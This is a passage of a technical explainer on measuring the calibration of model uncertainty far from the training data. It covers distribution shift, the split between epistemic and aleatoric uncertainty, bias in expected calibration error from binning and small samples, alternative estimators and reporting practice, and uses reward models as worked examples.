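# Measuring calibration of uncertainty far from the training distribution

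## What calibration means, and what distance from the training data changes

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. Statisticians have studied calibration since at least the 1980s, and large empirical studies of neural networks made it widely known in machine learning from 2017 on. It matters whenever people act on a model's probabilities and not only on its best guess. For example, a doctor treats a patient with a 40% risk of sepsis differently from one with a 5% risk. The standard way to measure calibration is to compare the model's probabilities with known outcomes on inputs similar to the training data. On inputs unlike the training data, that data constrains the model less, and the outcomes are often unknown.

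### Events, classes and intervals

For each input, a probabilistic model outputs a *predictive distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For a yes/no event, a single number is enough. For example, developers use reward models to score language models' responses. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses to the same prompt a person will prefer, using many comparisons that people have already made. Given a new pair, it might output 0.8 as the probability that a person will prefer the first response. It is calibrated at that level if people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs that receive 0.8. It is calibrated overall if P(Y = 1 | p̂(X) = p) = p for every value p that it outputs, where p̂(X) is the model's probability for input X and Y = 1 means that the event occurs.

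With more than two classes, testers usually look only at the largest probability, called the model's *confidence*. A model has confidence calibration if, among inputs with confidence c, its top class is correct in a share c of cases. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten inputs at confidence 0.7, where the model is calibrated if seven of its answers are correct but not if only four are. This condition does not test the probabilities given to the other classes. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) construct a forecast that always puts 40% on the first of three classes and 30% on each of the others, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast meets the condition, even though it always ranks the first class as most likely when the second is.

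The strictest notion in their hierarchy, auto-calibration, requires that, among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. It is hard to check in practice except for yes/no events, where many of the weaker notions are equivalent to it. The names of these notions can mislead readers. Resin and colleagues point out that an influential early paper called confidence calibration "perfect calibration", and that two papers use "top-label calibration" for different conditions.

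For a numerical outcome, calibration is usually checked on prediction intervals. Suppose a model predicts the rating, from 0 to 10, that a person will give a response, and gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true rating 90% of the time. *Interval coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside their ranges. If 450 of 500 ratings do, the intervals are calibrated at the 90% level. If 350 do, coverage is 70% and the intervals are too narrow. Statisticians check all levels together with the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the predictive distribution assigned to values at or below the one that occurred. If the predictive distributions are continuous and correct, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 90% of them lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

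### Calibrated for which inputs?

Each of these conditions averages over inputs, so whether a model is calibrated depends on which inputs occur and how often. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population of inputs. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the common notions of calibration for classifiers are marginal, meaning that they need not hold at any particular input.

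A model can be calibrated even if it has learned very little. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. It is calibrated, but its accuracy is no better than chance. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that errors can also cancel, so a predictor whose probabilities are too low for one group of inputs can still be calibrated overall if they are too high for the rest.

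A calibrated model can become overconfident when the population changes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half the pairs to which the reward model gives a 0.8 probability that people prefer the first response concern everyday questions, and half concern computer code. People prefer the first response in 90% of the everyday pairs and 70% of the code pairs. The average is 80%, so the model is calibrated at 0.8. Now suppose a software company uses the model, and nine tenths of the pairs at 0.8 concern code. The frequency falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. The model is now overconfident by eight percentage points, although neither the model nor people's preferences have changed.

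*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) proposed a stronger condition called *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated both overall and within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. A model that met this condition for "code" and "everyday questions" would have stayed calibrated after the move to the software company. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) reports that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which makes long lists of groups practical. The guarantee still covers only groups within the population that supplied the data, so it does not extend to kinds of input that this population lacks.

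### Three kinds of shift

The *source* is the distribution that the training and calibration data come from, and the *target* is the distribution or region where people use the model. A reward model is trained to predict comparisons, but developers usually use it to pick the highest-scoring of many candidate responses, or to train a language model until its responses score highly. The score is then a *proxy*, a learned or measured objective that developers optimize in place of the true one, which here is the response's actual quality. The resulting responses can differ from those in the source comparisons in several ways, which require different tests.

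The move from half code to nine tenths code is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change between source and target but the relation of outcome to input does not. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) write the source as p_source(x) · p(y | x) and the target as p_target(x) · p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the same in both. The source and target overlap if every kind of target input also occurs in the source. Source labels then still carry information about the target, so a tester can estimate calibration for the software company from the old data by counting the code comparisons more heavily.

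*Conditional shift* is a change in p(y | x). For example, physicians comparing two medical answers may prefer the one that laypeople rejected, even though the prompts and responses are the same. Because the inputs haven't changed, the shift can be detected only with labels from the target distribution.

In *extrapolation*, the model predicts for inputs that have zero probability under the source distribution. Suppose no response in the source comparisons was longer than 500 words, and the optimizer settles on responses of 800 words. The source distribution does not determine what people think of those responses, and *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) makes the same point about any conditional quantity outside the support of the data. A prediction for 800 words therefore rests on an assumption about how the relation between length and rating continues. *Engression*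 (2023) measures how much predictions depend on such an assumption by the worst-case disagreement between two functions that agree perfectly on the data. If the true function can change by at most L per unit of distance, then at a distance δ beyond the data one function may have risen by Lδ and another fallen by Lδ, which makes the gap 2Lδ. If the rating changes by at most one point per hundred words, 300 extra words allow a gap of six points on a ten-point scale. If we assume only that the function never decreases, the gap has no bound.

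The border between overlap and extrapolation is gradual in practice. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) studies an example in which a share η of the training inputs falls in the region of interest, and proves that n training examples give almost no information about that region unless η is at least on the order of 1/n. If one source comparison in a million resembles the target, ten thousand labeled comparisons will most likely include none like it.

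Real shifts mix these kinds. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) considers a model that predicts employment from demographic data. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The paper's method splits such a drop into three parts, due to more people of familiar but hard-to-predict types, a changed relation between demographics and employment, and people of types rare or unseen in West Virginia. The method can estimate the second part only for types of people common to both states, because the comparison needs data from both. The third part combines rare types with absent ones. That difference matters for a calibration test because a tester can give rare inputs more weight, which makes the estimate noisier, but cannot reweight inputs that are absent.

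### Where uncertainty off the data comes from

Many methods are meant to make a model less certain far from its training data, and most of them approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the functions the model might represent, and shifts weight towards functions that fit the data to give the *posterior*. The prediction averages over the posterior, and the disagreement among its functions is used to measure what the model has not learned. Gaussian processes do this directly on functions, using a kernel that sets how strongly the values at any two inputs vary together. The exact calculation is impractical for neural networks, so the methods approximate it. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starts. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the prediction. The Laplace method fits a bell curve around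 the trained weights, and variational networks fit a simple distribution to the posterior. All these methods output a predictive distribution and some measure of spread. The training data constrain the functions nearby, but far away the spread depends on the prior, the architecture and, for ensembles, the training procedure.

Better approximation does not remove this dependence. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) showed this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* by studying cases where inference is exact. With one popular kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only around training points. With the kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide network of a standard type, uncertainty does not follow the data like this. Their simplest example has two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once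 the data identify the right one, uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including regions with no observations. That confidence is justified if the true function is one of the two. They also fitted periodic data with a periodic kernel and a non-periodic one. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029), and its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. Accuracy on the source would favour the periodic kernel, but could not show whether the pattern continues.

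Izmailov and colleagues describe a mechanism for the opposite problem. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction and their posterior equals their prior. When noise lights up those pixels, the network multiplies them by random weights. This can greatly reduce accuracy. On a set of pixelated photographs, they cite 44% for a closely approximated Bayesian average, against 69% for a single conventionally trained network.

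### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers call the spread among plausible functions *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data or a better model would remove. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. If two poems are equally good and people split evenly between them, the reward model should predict 50% however much it has learned. But it might also predict 50% for two mathematical proofs because it was trained on no comparisons of proofs, and more comparisons would reduce that uncertainty. The usual formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual functions' predictions as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

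Researchers dispute whether this split is sound. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms are used for too many different quantities, including a model's own uncertainty, its performance against an outside reference, and the scatter in the reference data. A model can, for example, be certain and wrong. They also argue that the reducible part of uncertainty is well defined only after one has chosen a loss function, a learning method and a way of collecting more data, and that the usual formula only estimates this part, sometimes badly.

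Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use a coin to show how far definitions of epistemic uncertainty diverge. In their example, a learner has concluded that the coin either always lands heads or never does. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of models remaining. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which are supposed to be separate, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) add that methods which ignore a model's systematic errors overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a reward model is too simple to detect factual mistakes, such a method would count people's reactions to those mistakes as random disagreement.

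Young's example is the most directly relevant to distance from the training data. All training inputs lie in one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals a hidden bit, and the training labels carry no information about it. Under the usual formula, all the uncertainty in the second region is epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it, while one label from the second region removes it. Young concludes that calling uncertainty "reducible" means nothing unless one specifies which data would reduce it. The work is a single-author preprint, but this part of the proof is a few lines long and easy to check.

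In this example, the right forecast in the second region is 50%, but the labels there are either all 0 or all 1, depending on the hidden bit. A test on a thousand of these labels would therefore show the forecast to be wrong by 50 percentage points. The forecast is calibrated only across many such problems with independent hidden bits, because a thousand labels that all depend on one unknown fact count as a single observation when measuring calibration.

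A test of the whole predictive distribution does not require splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so it can set aside the dispute over how to split them. The dispute must be addressed when somebody claims that a particular number measures epistemic uncertainty.

### An agent that avoids uncertain options

Such claims matter in proposals to limit Goodhart failures, in which optimizing a proxy breaks its link with the true objective. The same problem occurs in offline optimization, where a designer must find the best protein or material using only a fixed set of past measurements. The designer fits a model to the measurements and follows its gradient towards higher predictions, which leads into regions where the model overestimates the true value. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* that offline methods often avoid regions of high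 uncertainty for this reason. They add that this relies on accurate uncertainty estimates, and that estimates from dropout and ensembles can be less reliable in practice than those from Gaussian processes.

Suppose an agent ranks responses by predicted rating minus twice the stated standard deviation. Response A has a predicted rating of 7 and response B one of 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent compares 6 with 8 and picks B. If B's true rating is 4, the penalty hasn't helped, because it was the same for both responses. Had the model given B a standard deviation of 3, B would have scored 3 and the agent would have picked A. The standard deviation of 0.5 may be perfectly calibrated on average over all candidates, if nearly all of them resemble A, but the agent needs a correct value for B, the option its own search found. If the stated uncertainty is too high, the agent passes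 over good options merely because they are unfamiliar.

Testing the figure at B requires a measure and a source of labels. Different measures detect different failures. For example, a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies has no calibration error on its own population, but a score that also rewards telling inputs apart will reveal that it can't do so. For labels, source comparisons are plentiful but may contain nothing like B. Collecting new comparisons of optimized responses costs money, and a larger model can replace the human raters but may share the reward model's mistakes. Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on some reference outside the model, but warn that it may be imperfect too. If raters overlook bugs in long programs, a reward model calibrated to their choices gives the probability that a rater will approve of the code, which can be well above the probability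 that the code works.

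## Calibration error and the choice of bins

Researchers most often summarize calibration in a single number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts labeled predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, where each bin counts in proportion to its number of labels:

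ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N counts all the labeled predictions, and n_b counts those that fall in bin b. Within that bin, acc(b) is the share of correct predictions and conf(b) is the mean confidence. Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of responses and knows which response people preferred in each. The reward model's confidence is the probability it gives to the response it scores higher, so this confidence is never below 0.5.

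| Confidence | Labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.0180 |

The last column sums to 0.052, so the ECE is 5.2%. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses absolute gaps. Testers often add a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, with overconfident bins below the diagonal. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists the common variants of the ECE, including the maximum calibration error, which uses the largest gap (six points here) instead of the average. Other papers average the squared gaps, which gives large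 gaps more weight.

All these numbers are estimates of the *true calibration error*, the average of |P(correct | confidence = c) − c| over the confidences that the model outputs on the whole population. The ECE on a finite test set can be too high because of sampling error and too low because gaps of opposite sign cancel within bins.

### Why small test sets inflate the ECE

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and all its confidences are close to 0.7. A tester sorts 500 labeled predictions into 15 bins of about 33 each. The accuracy in a bin is the mean of about 33 yes/no outcomes that each have probability 0.7, so its standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 33.3) = 0.079. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so a bin that is too high by chance does not offset one that is too low. For a roughly normal quantity, the mean absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about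 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in each bin is therefore 0.80 × 0.079 = 0.063, and the expected ECE is 6.3%, although the true calibration error is zero. With 50,000 labels, each bin holds a hundred times as many predictions, the standard deviation is ten times smaller, and the expected ECE is 0.6%.

The bias is smaller for models that really are miscalibrated, because a large true gap rarely changes sign by chance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives the general formula. If a bin's true gap is μ and its accuracy has standard deviation σ, the expected absolute gap is

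σ √(2/π) exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 65% in every bin, this gives an expected ECE of 7.8% on 500 labels. If the accuracy is 60%, the expected ECE is 11.0%. A calibrated model and one that is overconfident by five points therefore differ by less than two points in expected ECE. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that the approximate expected ECE falls as the test set grows, and falls fastest for well-calibrated models. They also show that estimates of how much a recalibration method improves a model depend heavily on the size of the test set.

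This is especially a problem in tests far from the training data, where labels are usually scarce. Suppose the calibrated model above is tested on 50,000 source labels and 500 labels from a shifted distribution, and is perfectly calibrated on both. Its expected ECE rises from 0.6% on the source data to 6.3% on the shifted data. The increase comes entirely from having fewer labels, but a reader might attribute it to the shift. A tester can avoid this mistake by comparing the shifted ECE with the ECE on random subsets of 500 source labels.

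The effect also appears in real evaluations. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) measured the same calibrated classifiers on between 10% and 100% of their test sets, over 100 random splits. ECE, maximum calibration error and a version of ECE with equal-count bins all changed significantly with sample size, while measures based on proper scoring rules barely changed. Small samples also make the ECE noisier. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 subsets at each of five sizes from 771 test sentences about gender bias, and the ECE varied much more between subsets of 50 than between subsets of 500.

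### How many bins, and where to put them

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) gives 15 bins of equal width as the usual choice. Neural networks tend to give very high confidences, so most predictions fall into the top bin or two. These bins then contribute nearly all of the ECE, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so it pools predictions at 0.95 with predictions at 0.999, although their stated error rates, 5% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of fifty. The lower bins may contain only a few labels each, so their accuracies are mostly noise.

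Equal-count bins split the crowded region more finely and avoid nearly empty bins, but they are wide where predictions are sparse. Nixon and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods when the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. If most confidences are extremely close to 1, however, neighbouring boundaries can almost coincide, which *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes as a numerical problem.

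With few bins, each bin averages over a wide range of confidences and can hide errors within it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 photographs. The measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins indicated that the error was at least twice as high. Using more bins reduces this problem but leaves fewer labels in each, so the sampling bias grows. For the calibrated model with confidences near 0.7 and 500 labels, the expected ECE is 3.7% with 5 bins, 6.3% with 15 and 11.6% with 50.

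Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both errors into one bound. They assume that the event's true frequency, as a function of the stated probability, changes by at most L per unit of probability. The expected distance between the ECE with B equal-width bins and the true calibration error is then at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / N).

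The first term comes from averaging within bins and shrinks as B grows, while the second comes from sampling and increases with B. The best B is proportional to the cube root of N, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3). The same rates hold for equal-count bins.

The bound is useful for choosing how the number of bins should grow with the number of labels, but it is too loose to correct a reported figure. If L = 1 and N = 500, the bound is smallest at about 18 bins, where it is 33 percentage points. With 50,000 labels and 83 bins, it is seven points. Futami and Fujisawa also note that the expected ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, because the two errors act in opposite directions.

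### Errors that cancel

Suppose a reward model gives confidence 0.8 to a thousand pairs. Half of them resemble the training data, and the model is right on 95% of these. The other half are far from the training data, and it is right on 65% of those. The overall accuracy is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, although the model is underconfident by 15 points on the near pairs and overconfident by 15 points on the far ones. As with the everyday and code pairs earlier, the error appears once the mix of inputs changes.

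More bins would not reveal this, because the two groups have exactly the same confidence and so share a bin however narrow the bins are. The true calibration error is therefore also zero. The only remedy is to compute calibration separately for near and far inputs, which is the idea behind the multicalibration condition of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

A separate problem is that errors at different confidences can cancel within a bin, which finer bins can reduce. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation and sampling error as the two errors that an ECE estimate must account for. If predictions at 0.81 are correct 71% of the time and predictions at 0.89 are correct 99% of the time, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 with equal numbers of both has an average confidence and an average accuracy of 85%. For any fixed set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct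 a case with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Their construction makes accuracy jump up and down within every bin, which is unlikely for a real classifier. Nixon and colleagues raise the more practical worry that an apparent improvement in ECE may be due to more cancellation.

They also give an example of cancellation between classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a recalibration method called histogram binning cut a classifier's ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%. When they computed the error separately for each class and then averaged, it fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Some of that 18.1% is probably sampling bias, because dividing the labels among ImageNet's thousand classes leaves few in each bin. Dividing inputs by distance causes the same problem. If 500 labels are split into five distance bands with 15 bins each, each bin has only about seven labels,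 and the expected ECE of the calibrated model in each band is about 14%.

A simpler statistic, mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole distance band, avoids this bias because it doesn't take the absolute value. Chance errors in either direction average out, so its expected value is the true average overconfidence. For 100 far inputs with 65% accuracy, the standard error is 4.8 points, which is small enough to detect an average gap of 15 points. The statistic cannot detect miscalibration in a model that is overconfident at high confidences and equally underconfident at low ones, so the ECE is still needed.

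### The probabilities of the other classes

The usual ECE, like confidence calibration, tests only the probability of the top class. Suppose a reward model predicts which of five ratings a person will give, and raters reserve the lowest for harmful responses. The model gives one response a 60% chance of the highest rating and a 5% chance of the lowest. An agent that tries to avoid harm depends on the 5%, which the ECE doesn't test. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumor and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and the smaller probability matters most for the patient's treatment.

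*Classwise ECE* bins the predicted probabilities for each class separately, compares them with how often that class occurs, and averages the results over classes. It needs more labels because rare classes occur only a few times. A bin of 33 predictions at 5% should contain fewer than two occurrences on average, so an observed frequency of 0% or 9% is weak evidence of miscalibration. Nixon and colleagues note that a classifier with many classes gives nearly all of them tiny probabilities, which dominate the average and make the error appear small. They suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, but this also removes predictions about rare, severe outcomes that a cautious agent might care about.

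Even classwise ECE does not test the full distribution. Gruber and Buettner arrange the common measures in a hierarchy and prove that an ECE of zero is the weakest condition in it. They also show that every measure that treats classes separately can be zero when a model's full vector of probabilities is far from calibrated. In their ten-class example, the error of the full vector is at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. This matters for decisions that depend on several probabilities together. With two classes, binning the predicted probability of one fixed outcome avoids the problem.

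### What no finite test set can determine

The true calibration error depends on the accuracy at each exact confidence, which can be hard to estimate even with many labels. A model with continuous outputs may give the confidence 0.70312 only once in a test set, and a single label provides almost no information about the accuracy at that value. An estimate therefore has to include labels from neighbouring confidences, which assumes that accuracy there is similar.

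Two hypothetical populations illustrate the problem. In both, a model gives confidences very close to 0.7. In the first, every prediction has a 70% chance of being correct, so the calibration error is zero. In the second, the range of confidences is divided into extremely narrow strips. The model is always right in a randomly chosen 70% of the strips and always wrong in the rest, so the true calibration error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If the strips are so narrow that no two test inputs have confidences in the same strip, the labels in both populations look like independent draws with a 70% chance of success, and no estimator can tell the populations apart.

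Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the general result for the squared error. If a model's outputs include an interval around c, then for any estimator and any number of labels there is a population on which the estimator's average error is at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.7 this is 0.105. The strips give the same figure. Their squared error is 0 in one population and 0.21 in the other, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.105 in one of them.

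A smoothness assumption rules out such strips. Futami and Fujisawa assume a limit on how fast the true frequency can change, and Chatterjee and Barber assume a limit on the total amount by which the gap rises and falls across all confidences. Either assumption is plausible for many classifiers on familiar data, although Kumar and colleagues stress that nobody can verify smoothness from the data. Rounding the model's outputs avoids the assumption. If a model reports only multiples of 10%, each value recurs many times, and the tester can estimate the frequency at each value directly. The result applies only to the rounded forecasts, which distinguish less finely between inputs.

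### Estimators that reduce the bias

*Debiased estimators* work on squared gaps. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the measured accuracy, so the estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance. In the example with 500 labels, the variance is 0.079² = 0.0063, which is also the average squared gap of the calibrated model, so the difference is zero on average. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives such an estimator and notes that it matches one meteorologists published in 2012. In simulations of a calibrated model, its estimates were closer to zero than those of the uncorrected version. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased estimator, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The correction assumes independent labels and does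 not address cancellation within bins. Individual estimates can be negative, and the result is a squared error, which readers cannot compare directly with a published ECE.

Roelofs and colleagues tested this and other estimators with a method they call *bias by construction*. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence. These curves let them calculate the true calibration error exactly. They then drew 1,000 synthetic test sets at each sample size and measured bias as the average estimate minus the true error. Equal-count bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. The method assumes that the fitted curves resemble the real ones. To support this assumption, Roelofs and colleagues showed that synthetic and real data gave similar ECE values.

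The same paper proposes an estimator that sets the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models but did worse on calibrated ones. When used to choose among three recalibration methods, it selected the same method as the best available reference for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard ECE. The method requires that accuracy never fall as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for models tested on data like their training data and explicitly exclude distribution shift. It may fail far from the training data, where a model can give its most extreme confidences to unfamiliar inputs that it gets wrong.

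*Kernel estimators* replace bins with an average around each confidence, weighted towards nearby predictions. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but someone must choose the width of the neighbourhood, and a poor choice causes the same errors as too few or too many bins. Of the estimators that Roelofs and colleagues tested, the kernel estimator had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models and by far the largest for realistic ones. They suggest that its settings suited the artificial distributions on which its inventors had tried it. A more recent method, smooth ECE, chooses the width automatically. It measures a smoothed quantity related to how far the model is from the nearest calibrated one, so its value is not an estimate of the ordinary calibration error.

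*Held-out recalibration* measures calibration error by predicting whether each of the model's probabilities is too high or too low. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the labeled data into five parts, fit a recalibration function on four of them, and use it only to make this decision for each prediction in the fifth. The estimator adds the probability minus the outcome (1 or 0) if the decision is "too high", and the outcome minus the probability if it is "too low". Suppose the model predicts 80% for an event whose true frequency is 65%. A correct decision contributes 15 points on average and a wrong one −15 points. Random decisions therefore give an average of zero, and perfect decisions give the true calibration error. Because the method uses separate labels to make and score the decisions, the estimate cannot exceed the true error on average.

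Berta and colleagues tested their estimator, V-ECE, on 344 classifiers for tabular data. They used a separate model to learn realistic patterns of miscalibration and drew new labels from it, so they knew the true error. On problems with more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators and recovered about 72% of the error in the median case. An existing kernel estimator overestimated the error in 99% of these tests. With two classes, V-ECE recovered 84%, but the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically just as accurate.

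The main drawback of V-ECE is that a low value can mean either that the model is calibrated or that the recalibration function was too poor to find the errors. V-ECE is therefore better suited to proving miscalibration than to certifying calibration. The smallest test set in the benchmark had 915 labels, and none of the experiments tested far inputs as a separate group. The computation takes one to three seconds per thousand labels. The method can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which is useful because an agent that avoids uncertain options is in danger mainly from overconfidence.

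Chatterjee and Barber's *rankECE* needs no bins or settings. The tester sorts the predictions by probability and subtracts each predicted probability from its outcome. The tester then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring differences are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If every predicted probability is ten percentage points too high, both differences average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls across the range of probabilities.

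In experiments with four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, rankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. The reference was itself a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so this comparison partly depends on binning. rankECE was also more accurate in the paper's simulations, where the true error was known, and its advantage was greatest when the gap oscillated quickly.

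The drawback of rankECE is its low sensitivity to simple errors in small samples. Under the paper's large-sample approximation, a calibrated model with probabilities near 0.7 and 500 labels has a 5% chance of a rankECE above 0.0154. A uniformly overconfident model reaches this value on average only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 12 points. By comparison, mean confidence minus accuracy crosses its own 5% threshold at a gap of 3.4 points. Roelofs and colleagues found similar limits when they simulated two binned estimators. With fewer than 500 labels, the estimators reliably detected miscalibration only when it exceeded 10%, and detecting 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 labels.

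### Reporting a calibration error

A tester should divide the inputs into bands by distance from the training data before looking at any labels, since otherwise it is easy to choose the boundaries that give the most striking result. For each band, the report should give the number of labels, the mean confidence, the accuracy, the difference between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE with equal-count bins. Recomputing the ECE with half and twice as many bins shows how much the result depends on the number of bins.

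The ECE should also be compared with the values that a perfectly calibrated model would produce at the same sample size. To simulate these, the tester keeps the model's confidences but, instead of using the real labels, marks each prediction correct at random with probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of ECE values that sampling error alone produces. For 500 predictions with confidence near 0.7 in 15 bins, the average is 6.3% and about 95% of the simulated values fall below 8.4%. An observed ECE of 8% on such a test set is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

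Bootstrap intervals show how much a result might vary with a different sample. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the statistic and repeats this many times. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for their intervals. Resampling adds a second layer of noise to each bin, which inflates the plain ECE. For the calibrated model with 500 labels, the average bootstrapped ECE would be about 9%, further from zero than the original 6.3%. The difference between confidence and accuracy does not have this problem, so its interval is easier to interpret. If several pairs share a prompt, the tester should resample whole prompts, because their labels are not independent.

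The table below applies this to a reward model with confidences near 0.8 and 500 labels in each of three bands. It shows expected results and approximate 95% intervals for the difference. Every row uses 15 bins.

| Band | Labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | ECE if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 500 | 95% | −15 ± 2 points | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 500 | 80% | 0 ± 4 points | 5.5% | 5.5% |
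| Far | 500 | 65% | +15 ± 4 points | 15.2% | 5.5% |
| All inputs | 1,500 | 80% | 0 ± 2 points | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The pooled ECE is the lowest in the table and exactly what a calibrated model would produce, even though the model is miscalibrated by 15 points in two of the three bands. The middle band, where the model is calibrated, has a higher ECE than the pooled data only because it has a third as many labels.

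## Proper scoring rules, and what accuracy leaves out

Suppose a tester runs two reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses far from the training data. Each model picks the response that people preferred in 750 pairs, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The *uniform* model has a confidence of 0.95 on every pair. The *varied* model has a confidence of 0.9 on 500 pairs, where it is right on 450, and 0.6 on the other 500, where it is right on 300. An agent that acts only on predictions with confidence of at least 0.8 makes 250 mistakes in 1,000 decisions with the uniform model, and 50 mistakes in 500 decisions with the varied one. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference. If the tester reports only that accuracy fell from 90% on familiar pairs to 75% on these, readers can't tell whether the models' confidence also fell.

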